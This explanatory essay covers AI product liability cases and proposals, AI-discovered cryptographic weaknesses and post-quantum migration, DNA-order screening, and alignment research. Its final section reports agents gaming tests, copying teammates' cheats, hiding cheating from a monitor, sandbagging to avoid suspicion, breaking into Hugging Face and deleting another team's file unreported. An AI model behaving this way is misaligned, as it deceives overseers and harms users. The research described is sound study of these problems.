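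The leading American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the claim go ahead. She treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, such as missing age checks and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms, but not for complaints about ideas or expressions. She also let Garcia pursue Google, which had allegedly supplied part of the technology.

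The company's free-speech defence depended more on what an LLM is. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge wasn't ready to treat words strung together by an LLM as speech, because speech expresses something and the company hadn't explained how these words did. Bender's view that LLM text has no communicative intent would help Garcia here, while someone who thinks LLMs express ideas has a reason to side with the company. But a court could accept Bender's view and still protect readers' access to the text. AB 316 doesn't affect this defence.

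No jury decided the case. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Character.AI had settled by June 2026. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope". The judge had ruled only that the claims could continue, assuming the allegations were true.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim need only show that this is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company can rebut the presumption. A company can usually still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific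 knowledge of the time.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive will make a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Moffatt, who lost only money, would get nothing under the directive.

| | Negligence in California | Strict product liability, as in *Garcia* | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
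| What the victim must prove | Carelessness that caused the harm | A defect that caused the harm | A defect that caused the harm, with help from the court in complex cases |
| Can the victim recover purely financial losses? | Sometimes | Usually not | No |
| A defence the company may try | It took reasonable care | The chatbot's words are protected speech | Nobody could have discovered the defect |

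In none of the three does the victim have to prove anything about the AI's mind.

EU countries also have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there would have to rely on older national rules, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

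### New lawsuits and proposals in autumn 2026

OpenAI was already facing more than 20 lawsuits in June, when Florida became the first state to sue it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more from two days in October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, and selling a harmful product. Their examples include chatbots that encouraged suicide or gave dangerous medical advice.

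The states also cite a summer incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. AB 316 doesn't govern claims under other states' laws, but four of the private plaintiffs sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI's lawyers can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that U.S. senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when people misuse it. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would be harder to apply because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and with a rogue agent there may be no such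 person.

European politicians are divided over whether product liability is enough. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI system to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates and fines companies, and it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

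Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development too. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also raises harm that AI agents cause before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive covers products on the market, so it might not apply to an agent that escapes from a test. It also compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

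### Harm that no company can pay for

A company that a court orders to pay damages may not have the money. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for its platform was more than $32 million, subject to court approval. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually have to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left.

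Bankruptcy also weakens deterrence. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. Its shareholders would therefore expect to lose money on a $50 million precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the precaution would be well worth its cost to society.

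Other victims will never identify a defendant. If criminals use a freely downloadable model to attack a hospital, investigators may be unable to tell which model they used. Even when the defendant is obvious, a suicide or a missed diagnosis can have several causes, and the company holds most of the records. The EU's presumptions would help with this, but AB 316 helps only if the company would otherwise blame the AI.

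The Children's Advocacy Institute used warnings of extinction to argue for AB 316, but an ordinary damages award can do less about extinction than about any other harm, because nobody would be left to sue.

The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would make companies pay for *uninsurable* risks, meaning harms too large for any award or insurance policy to cover, when those companies cause smaller harms of a related kind. They would do this through *punitive damages*, which are payments on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement here. In a simplified version,

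punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of a smaller incident that reaches court

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $10 million. If there is also a 10% chance of a smaller incident that leads to a lawsuit, the court should add $100 million to the compensation in that lawsuit. On average, the company then pays $10 million for the risk it imposed. Weil would charge more when the precautions needed to prevent the smaller incident would also have reduced the chance of catastrophe.

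The idea is clever because it makes a company pay while the company and the courts still exist. But the court has to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages in the example would be $10 billion, and at 1 in 10 million they would be $1 million. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such probabilities too unreliable for policy, and two juries could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand.

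The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. An extra $100 million for a $1 million injury would be 100 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could reply that the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused, but applying this to a hypothetical catastrophe would extend that reasoning much further.

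There are practical problems too. A small developer couldn't pay $100 million either, so Weil also favours compulsory insurance. A company that could owe that much for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it. The first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself, though the prospect of large awards for smaller accidents could still have made companies more careful.

AB 316 works the same way whatever someone forecasts about AI, but Weil's proposal depends on the forecast. Someone who thinks AI systems will never be able to cause a catastrophe would set the punitive damages at zero. They might still accept the insurance requirement, which would help victims of ordinary accidents when a company like Character.AI fails.

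### Whether an AI could be the defendant

Someone with the expansive view might want AI systems to become legal persons, able to own property, make contracts and appear in court. Companies are already legal persons, though nobody thinks they have minds. AI systems are not legal persons today, and the judge in *Garcia* noted that a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warned that personhood could let those who profit from AI avoid paying for the harm it does.

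AB 316 would offer limited protection against this, because it lets a defendant present evidence that any other "person or entity" was at fault. If an AI became a legal person, the developer in the hospital case could ask the jury to assign most of the blame to the agent. A judge might decide that the ban still applied, but the text doesn't limit which persons or entities may share the blame. The patient could then be left with a large claim against an agent that owns nothing.

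Legal personhood for AI wouldn't have to relieve developers of liability. Employees are legal persons, and their employers still pay for many of the mistakes they make at work. Lawmakers could likewise give AI systems some rights and keep their developers fully liable, or require each system to carry insurance. In California, they would also need to amend AB 316 so that the "person or entity" could not be the AI.

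The Children's Advocacy Institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog. Most people believe that dogs have minds and can suffer, and the law protects dogs from cruelty, but owners are still liable when their dogs bite someone.

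## Stronger defences: replacing vulnerable cryptography

A victim can sue only if they know someone has harmed them. If a spy agency records a company's encrypted messages today and breaks the encryption in ten years, the company may never find out. Its only protection is encryption that will still be secure then.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They haven't named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer *post-quantum*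 standards, which cryptographers designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Britain's NCSC then confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He had learned of it through classified channels and wouldn't say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

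### Why the replacement was already under way

Most secure connections begin with *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to everything they send. It also lets a company sign a software update so a phone can check where the update came from. Both uses depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. In RSA, a system from 1978, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs much shorter keys.

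In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, and people disagree about whether anyone will, but governments have prepared for the possibility. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the security researcher Steven Bellovin, recounts that the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later, it advised those who hadn't switched to save their money for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an open process to choose quantum-resistant algorithms and released the first finished standards in 2024.

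The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on a problem that resembles school algebra. The equations 3x + 5y = 21 and 2x + y = 7 are easy to solve, giving x = 2 and y = 3. The standards use hundreds of unknowns, numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and a small random error in each equation. As far as anyone knows, neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum one can find the unknowns in a reasonable time.

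Replacing the vulnerable cryptography was therefore justified long before AI companies found its weaknesses. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. Some organisations had treated the deadlines as optional because a quantum computer that could break encryption might never exist. Whitehouse said that this was no longer an appropriate defence. Organisations that had moved early to guard against quantum computers, a threat many people doubted, had also protected themselves against the weaknesses that AI companies found.

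They were also somewhat lucky, because the post-quantum standards happen to use different mathematics from the algorithms with the new weaknesses. A bank that followed the NSA's 2005 advice and moved from RSA to a small elliptic curve may have ended up worse off. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points out that the agency now tells operators to look for most elliptic-curve cryptography, except two larger curves, but doesn't list RSA. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers that 256-bit curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

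Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA with long keys. But Hurst adds that nobody has to settle this to know what to do. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend moving to ML-KEM first, and they would give that advice whether the attack came from a mind or a text predictor. The joint statement by ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US federal cybersecurity bodies, is far from neutral in its wording and refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence". A deflationist could still follow the advice without accepting that term.

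### The same destination at different speeds

Governments and companies agree on where to go but not on how fast.

| Who | Deadline before December | Response to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| US federal agencies | 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems, 2035 for everything | NIST is preparing a faster timetable |
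| British organisations | End of 2030 for the highest-priority systems | No change |

The federal dates come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report.

A discovery can be serious without being urgent for everyone, because cryptographers call an algorithm broken as soon as an attack needs less work than its designers promised. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. The real figures for the new attacks are secret, but a hypothetical attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster and would still take 40,000 years. A further millionfold improvement would cut that to two weeks. The urgency therefore depends on how soon the next improvements come.

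The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let x be the number of years that information has to stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the cryptography, and z the years until someone can break the old system. An organisation is already late if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital has to keep patient records private for 30 years and needs five years to change its systems. Even if it starts now, its old cryptography must last another 35 years to protect those records, because an eavesdropper can store today's traffic and decrypt it once the cryptography is broken. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release in which the NSA says that adversaries are already storing traffic for this purpose. Very few people, whatever they think of AI, would guarantee that the old cryptography will last that long.

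For signatures, x is close to zero. A forged signature on a software update is useful only while devices still trust the old key, so the hospital only has to finish the replacement before an attack becomes practical. If the work takes five years, someone who expects a practical attack in three should rush, while someone who expects it in twenty can wait until old equipment needs replacing. People with different forecasts should therefore agree that protecting long-lived secrets is urgent, but they may disagree about signatures.

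The value of z now depends partly on how quickly AI finds better attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found ways to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) noted that an attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Experts have to examine a smaller speed-up much more carefully, since nobody can run the full attack.

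The most dangerous attacks are therefore also the easiest to check. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI does best where a machine can check the answer, so a deflationist who accepts Marcus's explanation of the Riemann proof has good reason to expect rapid progress in codebreaking too. Someone with the expansive view might expect slower progress, for instance if they think human mathematicians have already found most of the weaknesses.

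How quickly a bank should replace its digital signatures depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose it can replace them in four years as part of normal maintenance, or in one year at an extra cost of 10 units. A practical attack before it finished would cost 100 units. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the three extra years add an expected loss of about 3 units, so the bank should choose the slower option. At 10% a year, the expected loss is about 27 units, so it should pay to finish sooner. The two options break even at about 3.5% a year. Nobody outside a few companies and agencies has the evidence to say whether the actual chance is higher or lower than that.

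### What haste costs

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a rushed version of the Y2K repairs, when companies spent years fixing software that couldn't handle dates after 1999. A hurried replacement costs more and can take important systems down. The secrecy makes this worse, because an organisation that doesn't know what is weak has to treat almost everything as suspect. If it knew that only one type of curve was weak, it could replace that first and test the rest properly. But publishing the details would help attackers who haven't found the weakness themselves, and Valsorda's analysis shows how much experts can infer from just a list of algorithms.

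Soghoian cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American air traffic, as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause. One outage is weak evidence about hurried updates in general, but the danger is well known. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers everywhere at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Installing an update on a few machines first, and keeping a way to undo it, takes a few hours and would prevent most failures of this kind. For all but the worst flaws, organisations can do this and still follow the NCSC's advice to patch within hours.

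New cryptography can also be weak in ways nobody has noticed. In 2022, an attack broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Bellovin jokes that using the result would take a quantum computer larger than the universe, and NIST (2026) says it remains confident in the standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic called itself "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

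Engineers can address this worry with little overhead by using a *hybrid* key exchange, in which two computers combine a key from an old algorithm with one from ML-KEM, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts a common hybrid after years of advising against hybrids, and he takes this as a sign of how much the agency wants people to hurry.

A longer-term answer is *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) tells organisations to keep up with a field that is developing faster than they are used to. Hurst suggests asking suppliers, before buying a device, how to change the algorithm it uses to check its own software. If that would mean replacing the circuit board, the customer can still buy something else. Agility reduces y in Mosca's rule, which helps however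 large z turns out to be. It also helps if the next weakness is in the new standards, so it is probably a better investment than any single algorithm.

Rushing to replace vulnerable cryptography can also mean neglecting other security problems. Valsorda wants the move to take priority over all other work on cryptography, but even he allows that flaws letting an attacker run programs on someone else's computer might matter more. A small clinic with three-year-old software has more to fear from an ordinary criminal than from a spy agency with a secret attack on elliptic curves. The NCSC advises most users to improve their general security and take a "measured approach" to the new standards. Many will have to do very little, since reputable services and automatic updates will make the change for them. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

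### Defences where the attack lands

Replacing vulnerable cryptography is an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. Its example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email to an employee, nothing in the text reveals whether the sender works in marketing or fraud. An email filter can detect that the same message went to a thousand people from a new address, and a browser can block the fake login page. These defences act when the attack reaches its target, so it makes no difference which model wrote the email, or whether a person did.

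This is a strong argument for cryptography. A company can train its own models to refuse to help with codebreaking, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they are doing, but it can't stop a foreign laboratory or a mathematician from finding the same weakness. Once a bank has replaced the weak algorithm, none of them can use that weakness against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have so far tended to favour defenders, who can run them on their own programs before release.

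Resilience requires thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies to spend money separately, often to prevent harm that would fall on someone else, whereas a company that makes a model can protect millions of users with one safeguard. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses. Institutions can be slow to act even when ordered to. Hurst gives the example of the US government, which ordered its agencies to secure their internet addresses with DNSSEC by December 2009. Almost seventeen years later, some federal addresses still lack it. Advocates of resilience therefore also need a plan to pay for the work and check that it has been done.

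### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The same idea is harder to apply in biology. Laboratories order DNA online by sending a company a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Many suppliers compare each order with the genes of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If an order matches, they check who placed it and why. This screening makes it harder to turn a dangerous design into a physical sample, whether a person or an AI produced the design.

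The case for screening DNA synthesis orders, like the case for post-quantum cryptography, predates current AI. Suppliers began screening in the 2000s because they feared that a person with ordinary training could misuse published genomes. A deflationist who thinks a chatbot only repeats textbooks should still want screening, because anyone can read the textbooks. Someone who expects AI to guide a novice through laboratory work, or to design new toxins, has a further reason to want it.

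But screening is easier to get around than a good cipher. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Screening has mostly been voluntary, so careful suppliers bear a cost that careless ones avoid. If even 5% of suppliers would fill a dangerous order, someone who tried ten at random would have a 40% chance of finding one. The risk falls if suppliers report refused orders to each other and to the police, because one refusal can then stop later attempts. Laws that require every supplier to screen would help more than better software at the careful ones.

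AI may also make the comparison less reliable. A protein can keep its function after a designer changes much of its sequence, so software that looks for familiar sequences may miss it. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI design tools had produced many variants of harmful proteins that screening software failed to flag. The variants existed only as computer designs, and the team worked with the software's developers to fix the problem before publishing. The updated tools caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. That is a good result for one round of repairs, but a determined person could still look for the remaining gaps.

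The two forecasts lead to different budgets. Someone who expects AI to add little to what textbooks already contain should spend mostly on getting every supplier to screen for known threats. If they expect AI to design new threats, they should also pay for software that predicts what a sequence does, and for vaccines, protective equipment and early outbreak detection in case screening fails. Both budgets would begin with universal screening, since better software is of little use at a company that doesn't run it.

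### When defence is too slow

Critics of resilience reply that defenders have to close every gap because attackers need only one, and that AI may produce some attacks faster than anyone can defend against them. Replacing cryptography takes years, while a model might find a weakness in days. A new virus could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine.

The cryptography case is somewhat reassuring because the people who found the weakness reported it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described an open letter in which more than 100 companies said there was only a limited window to strengthen defences. The companies wrote of a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), because AI can also help fix weaknesses that have built up for years. But the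 window lasts only while the companies with the best models stay ahead of attackers and keep their findings secret. Even then, new cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called this the best possible time for AI to get good at codebreaking, since the world is changing its algorithms anyway. His exception was if AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key cryptography depends on, which would leave no secure public-key algorithms to migrate to. Computer scientists call such a world Minicrypt. People there could still encrypt messages with a key they already share, but two strangers couldn't agree on a key over an open line. Banks would have to hand out keys in person, perhaps on a card at a branch, and online shops would need a trusted company to distribute keys for them.

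Green doesn't predict this, and nothing public suggests it is close. It would still be worth knowing which hospitals and power companies could keep working for a month if their secure connections failed, because a bad update could break those connections just as easily. For attacks that spread faster than people can respond, such as an engineered epidemic, preparation can reduce deaths but may not prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will soon make such attacks possible has reason to want limits on the models as well.

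## Alignment research: agents that cheat on their tasks

Alignment research tries to improve how a model behaves for its legitimate users, which limiting access to the model does not do. A deflationist may wonder why such research needs public money. If an LLM is only a tool, like a spreadsheet, it has no intentions to study, and making it work properly looks like the manufacturer's job.

*Reward hacking* is a good case for testing this objection. It means satisfying the test of a task instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that has to fix a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests. Researchers also call this cheating, but the word needn't imply that the system knows it is doing anything wrong. Reward hacking can have serious consequences. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the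 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### How training rewards a cheat

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. The grader checks that 1, 2 and 3 give 6, that 4 and 5 give 9, and that 10 and 20 give 31. The last answer is a typing error and should be 30. Training then goes as follows:

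1. The model writes 100 versions of the function. In 99 of them it simply adds the numbers. In one it also includes a line that returns 31 whenever the list is 10 and 20.
2. The grader gives a point to any version that passes all three tests. The 99 correct versions get nothing, and the cheat gets a point.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it writes versions like the cheat more often.
4. The model tries again, and the process repeats.

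If each round of training doubled the odds of cheating, a model that cheated 1% of the time at first would cheat 24% of the time after five rounds and 91% after ten. This could happen without anyone telling the model to cheat and without any intent to deceive.

Most tests are sound, but a few faulty ones are enough to reward cheating. If 50 of 1,000 problems have a faulty test, honest code can earn at most 950 points, while code written to produce whatever each test expects can earn 1,000. Problems that are too hard for the model also reward cheating, because the model may be able to fake an answer it can't work out.

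The obvious fix is to correct the test so that honest code earns the point too. Penalising cheating is riskier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The same four steps explain this, since attempts in which the model cheated without saying so escaped the penalty.

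### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its tests, much like the example above. The instructions prohibited cheating and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, and fixed the design and predictions of each one in advance. Most of the agents used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced these results:

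| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No one else's work | 7% |
| No one else's work, but a sentence stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy a teammate's cheat. Agents may treat the label as permission, or the teammate's code may simply show them a method that works. Both seem partly right. Agents copied an identical cheat much more often when the record listed it as accepted, so the label matters. But many also copied a rejected cheat, which gave them a method but not permission.

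An honest teammate could help by warning others about the faulty test, but timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. Over three further rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% if honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% if they posted warnings.

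These effects are large, and because Vaid changed one thing at a time, they are good evidence of causation. They are weaker evidence about ordinary workplaces, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which OpenAI agents picked up exploits from a shared message board. But the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much the board changed their behaviour.

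Vaid advises labeling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before then. A company could follow this advice whether its agents respond to social approval or merely continue the pattern in their context.

### How often models cheat

Some models gave in, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In early December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

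| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the top two rows, but not the difference between the top and bottom rows. All of these models predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. The difference must come from how developers build and train the models, which gives a deflationist a reason to want the research.

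At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company that ran GPT-6.2 Astra 100 times would have about a 55% chance of at least one cheat if ordinary tasks were as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, though they are probably less so. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an LLM classified only 6% of them as reward hacking. By far the most common specific complaint was that the agent had been overeager. Nobody has verified these reports, though, and they leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

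Detecting cheats is a research problem. AISI uses an LLM to search the records of its tests for cheating, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the LLM may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method is more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it can't detect other cheats.

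### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model that gets a low score on a test like Gray Swan's may do the task properly either because its user wants that or because it has learned that graders usually reward it. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, observers can't tell which reason applies by watching the model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

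Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers measured

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and one that sides with the company's leaders has a negative gap. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in the same course of reinforcement learning:

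- The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points.
- The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points.

More training had made the model much more sensitive to what it had read about the grader. In a separate experiment, the researchers used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They also measured an open OpenAI model that had already been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

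To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They trained the models on documents rather than giving them instructions, because a model may recognise an instruction about graders as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised such an instruction as a test and chose the users' preferred style.

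The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how OpenAI's products behave. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others, and the researchers can't rule out that some quirk of the documents favoured one side. But the central comparison is hard to dismiss. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, so a test under that condition alone would have made it look honest.

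### A faulty objective or early deception

One reading of these studies is that developers gave software a badly specified objective. They wanted working code but rewarded passing tests, and the software found ways to pass the tests without writing working code. On this reading, a cheating agent is like a thermostat next to a radiator, which controls the temperature it measures but leaves the rest of the house cold.

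On the other reading, cheating is an early form of strategic deception, in which the model keeps track of who is judging it and behaves well only as far as that benefits it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

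The thermostat comparison doesn't fit that case well, since no thermostat adjusts its readings to avoid an inspection. But a deflationist can still extend the first interpretation to it. Training rewards attempts that escape detection, and human writing has many examples of people hiding what they did, so a text predictor could produce such a sentence without having a plan. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. A deflationist can replace "beliefs" with "information from training" and still accept all the numerical results.

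If a faulty objective causes the cheating, repairing the objective should mostly solve the problem, but a model that is acting strategically may pass the repaired test and misbehave where nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Only the second kind fits the usual idea of a scheming machine, and their measurement can't separate the two.

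### What both readings support

Better task specifications are worth funding whether cheating is a software fault or an early sign of scheming, because they correct the objective in the first case and leave the agent fewer loopholes in the second. They include sound tests, hidden tests, and clear ways for an agent to report that a task is impossible. People who hold either view can also agree on measuring how models behave, because a buyer needs to know which model deletes other people's files, whatever the reason.

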